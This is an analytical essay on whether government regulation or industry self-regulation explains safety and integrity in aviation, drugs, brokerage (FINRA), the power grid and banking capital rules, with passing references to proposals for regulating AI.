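Eguiluz and colleagues credit regulation with a more than thousandfold improvement. By their figures, a passenger's chance of a fatal crash on each departure was 1 in 25,000 in the United States or Canada in 1959, and more recently 1 in 29 million in the United States or the European Union. Starting in 1959 makes the improvement look larger, because jet airliners had only just entered American service and a few crashes among few flights produce a high rate. From 1965 to 2010 the American rate per flight hour fell by a factor of 32, which is still a very large improvement.

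The effects of regulation and jets on safety are hard to separate, because American airlines began flying jets within months of the law that created the FAA. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) describes dramatic improvements in the first decade of jets. Jet engines were more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Jets also flew farther per trip, which makes the per-mile figures in the table look better than they should. Landing takes about 1% of flight time but accounts for 35% of recent fatal accidents, so a longer flight lowers the risk per mile without making the landing any safer.

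Better aircraft probably explain a good part of the gain in aviation safety. Airbus sorts jets into four generations and gives ten-year average rates of fatal accidents. The first two generations had 2.45 and 1.11 fatal accidents per million flights, but most of those flights took place decades ago. The third and fourth allow a better test because both flew in the ten years to 2025, under the same regulators. Their rates were 0.14 and 0.04. Airbus attributes much of that gap to electronic controls that keep a pilot from pushing the aircraft beyond safe limits. Airbus has an interest in that conclusion, since its planes make 79% of fourth-generation flights. Better-run airlines may also buy newer planes, which would account for some of the gap.

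Terrain warning systems show how technology and law can work together. Crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground fell by 87% between the second and third generations of aircraft, and Airbus credits better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Private engineers invented the warning system, but the FAA made airlines install an early version after the Dulles crash. Some airlines would have bought it anyway, but the rule also covered those that wouldn't have.

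With radar, the government mostly provided the money and staff to build and run the air traffic control system, which is different from regulating companies. Airlines deserve more of the credit for training. In 1981, United began teaching crews to share information and challenge a captain's mistakes, years before the FAA required such courses.

According to IATA, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, European airlines 1.16 and North Asian airlines 0.14. Hardware can't fully explain these differences, because the same few manufacturers sell jets all over the world. Weak oversight may be one reason, but poorer airlines also fly older planes and use worse airports. Diligence in one legal duty doesn't guarantee safety either. The former Soviet states in IATA's data completed 81% of their accident reports, more than any other region, but their overall accident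 rate was still about twice Europe's.

Private flying in the United States had 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2024, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, more than a hundred times the recent airline rate. The FAA regulates both but is much stricter with airlines. Private pilots also have less training and simpler aircraft, so stricter rules can't account for all of the difference in accident rates.

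There is also some evidence for self-regulation in aviation. Airlines that pass the safety audit run by IATA, the airline trade association, had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. But careful airlines may be more likely to seek the audit, and all airlines need a government's permission to fly.

This evidence is not enough to calculate what share of the improvement in safety came from regulation. Regulation's clearest contributions were getting reluctant airlines to adopt proven equipment and making companies disclose the failures that engineers learned from.

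### How medicine makers came to bear the burden of proof

Before 1938, an American company could sell most new medicines without first showing the government that they were safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, but not its toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

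The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency raised no objection within a set period, initially 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

The next disaster happened mostly outside the United States. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, left more than 10,000 babies with severe abnormalities, according to Eguiluz and colleagues. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company seeking approval that its safety evidence was inadequate, and the drug never went on sale. Some American women still took it because the company had given samples to more than a thousand doctors as part of a supposed trial.

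Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required makers to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked, and to report side effects after approval. The amendments also tightened the rules for trials and ended approval by default. Thalidomide was an odd reason to require proof of effectiveness, since the drug did work as a sedative and the safety law of 1938 had already kept it off the American market.

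The law put the burden of proof on drug makers by changing what happens when nobody knows whether a drug is safe and the FDA does nothing. Before 1938, the company could sell the drug. Between 1938 and 1962, it could sell the drug after a waiting period. Since 1962, it has needed the FDA's approval first.

To get a drug approved today, a company first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then notifies the FDA that it wants to test it on people. The agency has 30 days to object. The first trials usually look for safe doses in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Later trials test the drug on patients, and the largest typically compare hundreds or thousands of people who get it with others who get a placebo or an existing treatment. The company then submits its data, and FDA reviewers analyse the evidence themselves before deciding. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* presents clinical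 research as a model for AI but warns that any check before release would have to keep changing because AI capabilities change so fast.

### Peltzman's estimate of the cost

A regulator that demands proof will sometimes keep a good drug from people who need it. These victims are harder to see than those of a bad drug, because journalists rarely blame regulation when a patient dies while a treatment is awaiting approval.

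The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this drawback in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient was new to the market. Companies introduced roughly 40 a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. He used data from before 1962 to build a statistical model that linked the number of new drugs to the size of the market in earlier years. The model predicted that introductions would have stayed near their old level, so he attributed the shortfall to the law.

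Peltzman then looked for an offsetting benefit. If many new drugs had been useless before 1962, doctors should have gradually stopped prescribing them, and sales of new drugs should have held up better once the law screened out the useless ones. He found little sign of such a change. Overall, he estimated that the amendments cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10% tax on medicines would have.

One objection is that the number of new drugs was already falling from a late-1950s peak when Congress acted, perhaps because researchers had used up the easier discoveries. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. Over that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States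 and about threefold in Britain, so something other than the American law caused much of the decline. But the remaining gap suggested that the amendments had roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. Peltzman was therefore probably right that they reduced innovation, but wrong about how much.

FDA officials replied that most of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones, and that important advances had continued at about the same pace. Counting new ingredients can't show whether they were right, because a cure and a near-copy each count as one.

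Peltzman's test of the benefits is weaker than his count of new drugs. It assumes that doctors could tell from experience which drugs worked, which is difficult when many patients recover anyway. The 1962 law also made the FDA review drugs that it had approved since 1938 on safety alone, and the agency used panels from the National Academy of Sciences to judge them. By 1984 it had dealt with more than 3,400 products and found over 1,000 of them ineffective. Some of these may have sold very little, so the count doesn't show how much money patients wasted, but it does show that many ineffective drugs had stayed on the market for years despite doctors' experience with them.

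In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that FDA reviewers were already considering effectiveness before the law required it in 1962. If so, Peltzman's comparison of the years before and after that date misses some of regulation's benefits and harms.

Some of the delay in approving new drugs came from slow reviews rather than from the demand for proof. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Approval times fell sharply over the following decade, while companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective.

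## The case for self-regulation under government supervision: brokers and the power grid

The FDA needed drug companies' fees to speed up its reviews, and INPO needed the NRC's powers to bring about change at Peach Bottom. Supporters of supervised SROs want to combine an industry's money and expertise with a public agency's authority. American brokers have worked under a version of this arrangement since 1939, and power companies adopted one after the largest blackout in the country's history.

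### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes a similar body for AI. Its $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's. Every broker has to join, so a firm gains nothing by leaving. Because Congress set up the system, members can agree on common rules without breaking antitrust law.

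FINRA's rules cover how brokers treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. The SEC must approve major changes to these rules after public comment, a process that often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations. Many firms settle. If a firm fights the charges, a three-member panel hears the case, and the loser can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court of appeals. An appeal within FINRA normally suspends the penalty. The penalty is not suspended during an appeal to the SEC unless the SEC orders it, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) explains.

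Most penalties are modest by Wall Street's standards. In sanctions published in April, FINRA (2026) fined Velocity Capital $125,000 and suspended two people at another firm for a year each in a case about warning signs that investors never heard about. FINRA's June list (2026) includes a firm that moved 114 customers from one annuity to another at an average extra cost of $8,719 each. The online broker Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 over claims that it did not properly check the quality of customers' trades, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*.

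These cases show that FINRA punishes its members, but not how much misconduct it misses. Between 2008 and mid-2013, it disciplined very few investment bankers, although their deals can involve far more money than a retail customer's account. Bankers may have behaved well, or the SEC may have handled the worst cases, but FINRA may also find it easier to pursue small brokers than bankers whose employers help fund it.

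### From the Maloney Act to the Nasdaq scandal

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely free to govern themselves. The Cato Institute quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, who wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" and hoped never to use it. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and the next year those brokers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD).

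A broker could legally stay out of the NASD, but members could deny non-members the discounts they gave one another. From the 1960s the SEC regulated the remaining non-members directly. In 1983 Congress ended this direct regulation and made membership compulsory.

By then Congress had strengthened the SEC. The exchanges had used their freedom partly to protect their members' incomes. For generations, the New York Stock Exchange had forbidden its brokers to charge less than a fixed commission. The SEC ended fixed commissions in May 1975. A month later, Congress made many more of the SROs' rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review and gave the agency more power to rewrite the rules itself.

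Even so, the SEC missed the NASD's worst failure. The NASD owned Nasdaq, a market where dealers quoted one price to buy a stock and a higher price to sell it, and kept the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest normal spread was 12.5 cents. If every dealer avoided odd eighths, such as one-eighth or three-eighths, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again would then pay an extra $125.

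Finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994). Dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of them, including Apple. Differences in trading activity and other ordinary influences on spreads could not explain this pattern, and they asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

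Newspapers reported the finding in late May 1994. Dealers in Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Amgen almost immediately began quoting odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers' costs had not halved overnight, so the sudden change was stronger evidence of coordination than the original pattern. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case, which 24 dealers settled in 1996, and dealers paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

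In August 1996 the SEC reported that the NASD had failed to properly investigate signs of the pricing convention and that dealers had too much influence over it. The agency censured the NASD and made it commit another $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. The NASD had already begun to move regulation into a separate subsidiary, on the advice of a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman. It now also had to fill at least half its board seats with people from outside the industry. It later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers to form FINRA.

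The SEC had held the powers it needed since 1975, but it did not know that something was wrong until it learned this from two academics who could study the dealers' quotes. Outsiders could not have studied INPO's grades in the same way, because the grades were secret.

Separating the regulator from the market removed one conflict of interest, but it did not make either the self-regulator or the SEC reliable. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran an enormous fraud from a firm that belonged to the NASD and then to FINRA, until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite repeated warnings. FINRA responded by creating an office for whistleblowers.

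### Why members prefer weak enforcement

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) offers a theory of why an SRO would go easy on its members even when they compete hard with one another. In its model, a broker invests a customer's money. The customer cannot see the result, so the broker can report a poor one and keep the difference. The SRO decides how often to investigate poor results and how heavily to punish a broker who lied.

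Besides relying on the SRO's investigations, the customer can guard against cheating by offering the broker a success fee large enough to make honesty more profitable. The less often the SRO investigates, the larger that fee must be.

Suppose an investment returns $200 or $20 with equal probability. A broker who lies about a good result hides $180, and if the SRO catches him, he loses all of it. If the SRO investigates a third of poor reports, lying earns him an average of $120, two-thirds of $180, so the customer must offer a $120 fee for reporting a good result. Now suppose 100 potential customers have alternatives whose values are spread evenly between $5 and $105, and each invests only if the broker offers more. The table leaves out the cost of investigations and assumes everyone cares only about average returns.

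| Poor reports investigated | Fee after a good result | Customer's average return | Customers who invest | Brokers' total expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $180 | $20 | 15 | $1,350 |
| One-third | $120 | $50 | 45 | $2,700 |
| Two-thirds | $60 | $80 | 75 | $2,250 |

The brokers earn most when the SRO investigates a third of the reports. If it investigated none, most customers would stay away, and if it investigated more, the brokers would have to accept smaller fees. Customers do better when it investigates two-thirds. Competition does not help them, because a broker who offered to work for less than $120 would have a reason to cheat, and customers know it. Controlling enforcement therefore gives the brokers much of the power of a cartel without any agreement on prices.

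The SRO chooses differently when a government agency can also investigate. In the model, the agency wants what is best for customers, but its investigations cost more because it knows less about the business, and customers pay that cost. The agency sees how strict the SRO is before deciding whether to add its own investigations. If the SRO is lax, the agency steps in, the brokers' fees fall anyway, and the extra cost drives some customers away. The SRO therefore does better to investigate just often enough to keep the agency out.

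Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) quantify this choice in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, allowing for investigation costs and for brokers who dislike risk. In the main version of their model, an SRO that investigates 32% of poor reports earns 17 points if the government does nothing. But the government's best response is to investigate as well, which cuts the SRO's score to 10. If the SRO investigates 67%, the government does not investigate and the SRO earns 11.

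They then had 168 people in Prague play the SRO or the government for ten rounds. At first, fewer than half the pairs typically made the choices the theory predicted, but 50 to 60% did in the last few rounds, compared with 11% if they had chosen at random. Those playing the government nearly always found their best response by the end. Those playing the SRO had more trouble because they had to work out how the government would react. The players saw tables of payoffs calculated from the theory, so the experiment tests whether people can find the best strategy, not whether real SROs face those payoffs.

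According to the theory, an effective threat of intervention leaves the SEC with nothing to do, so inaction may be a sign of success, though it could also be a sign of negligence. The theory also assumes that the government can see how strict the SRO is, which did not hold in the Nasdaq scandal.

The model also concerns cheated customers, who can take their money elsewhere, so even an unsupervised SRO does some policing. People who live near a dangerous plant cannot protect themselves by refusing to buy from it. An SRO for that kind of hazard would have less reason to be strict on its own and would need a stronger outside threat.

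In a later paper, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) show that adding an SRO can even leave customers worse off while benefiting its members. The SRO's investigations can take the place of the reputational damage that would otherwise discipline a dishonest firm.

### The power grid before and after 2003

Power companies depend on one another more directly than brokers do. The American grid connects 5,800 major power plants through more than 450,000 miles of high-voltage lines, according to figures Hammond cites. When a line fails, its load shifts to other lines, which may overload and fail in turn, so one company's neglect can black out another company's customers several states away.

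After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, power companies founded NERC, which wrote voluntary reliability standards and relied on peer pressure to enforce them. No government regulator like the NRC backed it. On 14 August 2003, power lines owned by the Ohio company FirstEnergy touched overgrown trees and shut down. The company's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failures spread until about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had lost power.

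A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several of NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine the company. The task force's main recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations.

Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC chose NERC as the official reliability organisation in 2006, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. After a blackout in Florida in February 2008, the utility Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million, whereas FirstEnergy had paid no fine under NERC's standards for an earlier, far larger blackout.

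FERC has less control over NERC's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. It can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the standard itself. Congress wanted engineers who knew the grid to draft the standards, but most of those engineers work for the companies that must comply, and the industry votes on the drafts. In 2010 FERC objected that these votes could block a standard it had ordered, and NERC then created a way for its board to bypass a vote against one.

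When FERC uses its power to order a standard, the system can move quickly. In April 2013 gunmen fired on a substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security, and NERC met the deadline.

Protection against cold weather took much longer. In February 2011 a freeze shut down power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and staff from FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for winter. NERC issued guidance, which companies could ignore. Ten years later, another freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses in Texas, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. The first binding standards for cold weather took effect in 2023. FERC, as the supervisor, could have ordered a standard after 2011, so it was partly to blame for the delay.

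No American blackout since 2003 has been as large as that year's, but blackouts on that scale are so rare that this could be luck, and companies also installed better monitoring equipment after 2003. The period before the 2005 Act provides better evidence for it. Power companies then had expertise, an industry body and an obvious interest in one another's reliability, yet a company could break the standards without being fined.

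### Does supervision turn into government control?

The Cato Institute objects that an SRO gradually becomes a branch of the agency that supervises it. In 1975 the government began to use the power that Douglas had said it should keep in reserve, and since then the SEC has increasingly determined FINRA's rules and reviewed its decisions. On this account, too little supervision leaves a private body wielding public power with nobody in charge of it, while close supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

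Thomas replies that an SRO's rulemaking is still much faster than legislation or litigation. He adds that whenever the SEC has compared the SRO model with alternatives, it has concluded that the gains in expertise, flexibility and cost outweigh the risks of capture and of rules that protect existing firms. The SEC is not a neutral judge, however, because FINRA does work that the SEC would otherwise have to pay for.

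Congress enlarged the SEC's role after the exchanges had fixed commissions, and the SEC tightened its oversight of the NASD after dealers had kept spreads wide. If an SRO tends to drift toward leniency, as DeMarzo and colleagues predict, its supervisor will have to intervene more as it finds each new failure. In that case, federalisation is partly a sign that supervision is working, and Congress should not expect an SRO to remain as cheap and quick to adapt as it was at the start.

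### Can a member get a fair hearing?

Frank Black's case shows how much harm a private regulator can do before the SEC reviews its decision. FINRA brought charges against Black and his firm, Southeast Investments, in 2015. A panel fined them $243,000 and barred Black for life. FINRA's appeal council cut the fines to $146,000 but kept the bar. Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and remained barred while he waited more than four and a half years for a decision.

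In December 2023 the SEC lifted the bar, halved the remaining fines and sent part of the case back, because FINRA had handed over some evidence too late. FINRA dropped that part in 2025. Supporters can point out that the SEC corrected the error. The SEC has overruled other private bodies too. Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban* describes how it cancelled a fine that a clearing agency had imposed. But Black lost years of work in the meantime, and such a long delay makes a right of appeal worth much less.

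Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers, calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. He argues the SEC relies on a record FINRA compiled, under procedures that give the accused fewer chances to present evidence than a court would. Black's case suggests Kennedy overstates the point, since the SEC used FINRA's record in that case to rule against FINRA.

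Some of these faults have ordinary remedies. Congress could set deadlines for the SEC's reviews or suspend lifetime bars during an appeal, though a suspension would let some dishonest brokers keep working. Thomas suggests that the law creating an SRO include protections like those of the Fifth Amendment for people under investigation. FINRA also appears open to outside proposals that would give firms more transparency and more opportunity to defend themselves early, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

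### The constitutional challenge

Other critics think no procedural change can fix FINRA's problems, because the Constitution forbids a private body to do FINRA's job. Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has pressed this argument furthest. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices. It ordered the firm to repay more than $2.3 million, stop the violations and leave the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA and, in October 2022, also sued. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel Alpine, alleging that it had violated the order to stop more than 35,000 times, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

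Alpine argues that FINRA has been delegated too much power. Courts let private bodies help regulate as long as a public agency keeps the final say, but FINRA could have put Alpine out of business before the SEC looked at the case. Alpine also argues that FINRA's officials were not properly appointed. The Constitution prescribes how officers who wield federal executive power are appointed, and for most important posts the President nominates them and the Senate confirms them. FINRA's officials enforce federal law, but no President nominated them.

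In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine before an SEC review. All three judges agreed on that but split two to one over FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). Judge Justin Walker, who wanted to go further, objected that the SEC controls none of FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings. FINRA changed its rules so that expulsions under its fast procedure now wait for SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that the Justice Department had advised against taking it, partly because Alpine had already won relief on the delegation argument.

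The case returned to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that the eighth claim, that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury, belongs in an appeals court. Howell held that FINRA is a private organisation subordinate to the SEC, so its staff are not federal officers. She noted that FINRA's predecessor began in 1939 "without any government intervention", although the brokers who founded it used a law that Congress had passed for the purpose. One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal.

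Judges elsewhere have given FINRA's critics some encouragement. The North Carolina court that heard Black's challenge dismissed it in March 2026 because he could now go to an appeals court, but the judge called Walker's opinion persuasive. In June another appeals court rejected a brokerage owner's claim that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered, but it raised doubts about penalties imposed without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in July supporting another challenge in Washington. Its lawyer Zac Morgan sums up the objection as "the presidency can't be privatized" in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026).

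A court has also asked more of the supervisor. Mealey's *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (2026) reports that a broker petitioned the SEC to strike down FINRA's arbitration rules and the agency sent a "boilerplate" refusal. The federal appeals court in Washington told the SEC to explain the refusal properly.

FINRA's two main defences are hard to strengthen together, because it answers the delegation argument by stressing the SEC's control and the appointments argument by stressing that it is private. Congress could settle the appointments question by having the SEC choose FINRA's board. Congress did this in 2002 for the board that oversees company auditors, and in 2010 the Supreme Court let that board continue after making its members easier to remove. FINRA would then have a firmer legal basis, but brokers would no longer choose any of its board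 members.

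## Do firms limit risks that fall on others? Banks before and after 2008

Customers can withdraw their money from a broker they distrust, which gives brokers some reason to police themselves. Defenders of self-regulation in banking make a similar argument about a bank's owners and lenders. Shareholders lose money first when loans go bad, so they should want careful managers. Other banks and investors who lend to the bank could lose money too, so they should watch it closely. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve (the American central bank, or Fed) from 1987 to 2006, was the most influential advocate of this view. As late as 2008, he wrote that loan officers knew far more than bank regulators about the firms they dealt with.

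Critics reply that limited liability can make a gamble attractive to a bank's owners even when it loses money on average. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, paid for with $97 billion of borrowed money and $3 billion from its owners. It can make a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $2 billion and a 10% chance of losing $20 billion. On average, the bet loses $200 million. But the owners can't lose more than their $3 billion, so on average they gain $1.5 billion. If they had put in $20 billion, they would bear the whole loss and turn the bet down.

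The people who lent the other $97 billion may not object or even charge more, because depositors with government insurance have little reason to check on their bank, and other lenders may expect the government to rescue it. Regulators therefore require the owners to put in a minimum stake, called capital. In the years before 2008, regulators let the largest firms do much of the work of calculating how much capital was enough.

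### The SEC's voluntary programme

In 2004 the SEC regulated the brokerage businesses of Wall Street's investment banks but not their parent companies. The European Union was about to restrict foreign financial groups that had no supervisor for the group as a whole. The SEC offered the banks the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme, under which a parent company that agreed to SEC supervision would satisfy the EU, and its brokerage business could use its own risk models to calculate its capital. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns all joined.

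Under the ordinary rule, a broker deducted a fixed percentage from the value of each security it held, to allow for a fall in price. The new method replaced those percentages with the firm's own estimates. GAO explains that the SEC expected the deductions to shrink, so it added safeguards. A broker had to warn the SEC if its capital before these deductions fell below $5 billion. The parent company was expected to hold capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and enough cash to last a year without unsecured loans. A team of three SEC staff monitored each firm, and seven inspectors covered all of the firms.

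Bear Stearns collapsed even though it had met its capital and liquidity requirements the whole time it was in the programme, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). It had to hold $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, and in early March 2008 it had $21 billion. Then rumours spread, and within a week lenders were refusing to lend even against good collateral. The Fed provided emergency money, and JPMorgan Chase bought the firm with the Fed's financial support.

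Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC division in charge of the programme, later testified that supervisors had not foreseen a run on a well-capitalised securities firm, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC What Wasn't Working and Why* (2009). Bear Stearns understood this danger better than its regulator did, as defenders of self-regulation would predict. From November 2006 it tried to find lenders who would commit in advance to secured loans, and it tested whether it could survive 60 days without assuming that such loans would always be available. Even so, it did not raise new capital in 2007 or 2008.

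The SEC's staff had also noticed that Bear Stearns' holdings of mortgage securities had grown beyond the firm's internal limits. They had seen that its risk managers were short of staff, sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages, and worked so close to the traders that their independence was in doubt. But the SEC did not make the firm reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. It had also approved four of the five firms for the programme before finishing its inspections, and it let their internal auditors do work that the rules reserved for outside auditors.

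By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and the last two firms were becoming bank holding companies under the Fed. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said the past six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the SEC's authority.

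Cox's explanation is convenient for his agency and only partly convincing. The SEC had more leverage than he implied, because a firm that left the programme would have faced restrictions in Europe. But the inspector general's expert found that SEC staff acted as if they had no mandate to demand more capital while a firm's ratio stayed above 10%. A regulator with clear legal powers might have been more willing to demand it. The inspector general did not try to establish what caused the collapse, and the division that ran the programme called the report fundamentally flawed.

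### Did the SEC abolish a 12-to-1 limit on borrowing?

According to a popular account of the crisis, the 2004 rule abolished a limit of 12 dollars of debt for each dollar of capital, and the investment banks then borrowed 30 dollars or more. In Senate testimony, the law professor John Coffee (2009) argued more broadly that the SEC had in effect abandoned its old capital rule and "deferred to a system of self-regulation".

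The claim about the 12-to-1 limit is mostly wrong. The old rule let brokers choose between two tests. One capped a broker's debts at 15 times its net capital, with a warning to regulators at 12 times. The other required capital of at least 2% of what customers owed the broker, and most brokers that held customer accounts used this test. Neither test applied to the parent companies, and the 30-to-1 figures come from those companies' accounts. GAO concluded that the firms had no explicit limit of this kind before or after 2004.

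The table shows total assets per dollar of shareholders' equity at four of the five parent companies, from GAO's analysis of their annual reports.

| Parent company | 1998 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |

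Three of the four firms had higher ratios in 1998, long before the programme, than in 2006. All four ratios rose between 2004 and 2007, but that alone doesn't show that the new rule caused the increase. SEC staff told GAO that the brokers generally had not used their models to take on larger positions, and officials at one firm attributed its extra borrowing to market conditions and business opportunities.

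The critics still have a point, because the SEC did not set a simple limit on the investment banks' borrowing, as bank regulators already did for commercial banks. Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for each dollar of equity before it collapsed, so a fall of about 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out that equity. The SEC decided against such a limit partly because it treats a Treasury bond and a risky mortgage security alike, and partly because firms can evade it by moving assets off their balance sheets.

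The six largest American broker-dealers were still using the model-based method after the programme ended, when American Banker's *SEC Exemption That Fanned Crisis Remains on the Books* called for its repeal.

### How a lower risk estimate saves a bank capital

The investment banks' models came from a wider experiment in letting banks measure their own risk. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators from major economies, writes capital standards that member countries put into law. Its first standard, Basel I, sorted loans into a few broad classes. A safe mortgage and a risky one could require the same capital, which gave banks a reason to make the risky one because it paid a higher interest rate. Basel II, published in 2004, was meant to fix this by letting banks estimate the risk of each loan with internal models approved by their supervisors.

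For a loan to a company, the Basel II formula is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

K is the capital required for each euro lent. PD is the bank's estimate of the chance that the borrower defaults within a year, and LGD is the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. R measures how much borrowers tend to get into financial trouble at the same time, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The term that starts with N is the default rate that would be exceeded in only one year in a thousand. The formula subtracts PD because a bank should already have covered its ordinary losses in other ways.

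Regulators fixed the formula, including how R and m depend on PD, but the bank supplied PD. The table assumes that the bank loses 45% of a defaulted loan and that loans last two and a half years.

| Reported chance of default | Capital needed for €100 million of loans | Loans that €10 million of capital can support |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | €9.2 million | €109 million |
| 1.5% | €8.4 million | €118 million |
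| 1.0% | €7.4 million | €135 million |
| 0.5% | €5.6 million | €180 million |

A bank that reports a 1% chance of default on its loans when the true figure is 2% needs about a fifth less capital. It can lend about a quarter more with the same money from its owners, but if the loans go bad, it has less capital to absorb losses before they reach creditors or taxpayers.

### What German banks did with their models

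Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested whether banks used this freedom to their own advantage. Germany introduced the model-based approach in 2007. Supervisors had to approve each model, so banks moved loans to it one portfolio at a time. For several years, the same bank could have some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups loan by loan.

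Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates of default were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the table above, an error of that size at a reported rate of 1% would save the bank 13 to 20% of its capital. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reported that loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, yet carried significantly lower risk weights.

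An honest mistake could explain part of this, because the new system started just before a severe recession, and almost any model built on earlier data would have predicted too few defaults. But the recession doesn't explain why the banks with the most to gain from low estimates underreported risk the most. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, so their loan officers seem to have known about the risk that the models missed. Greenspan was right about how much loan officers know, but the banks had no reason to pass that knowledge on to the people who set their capital.

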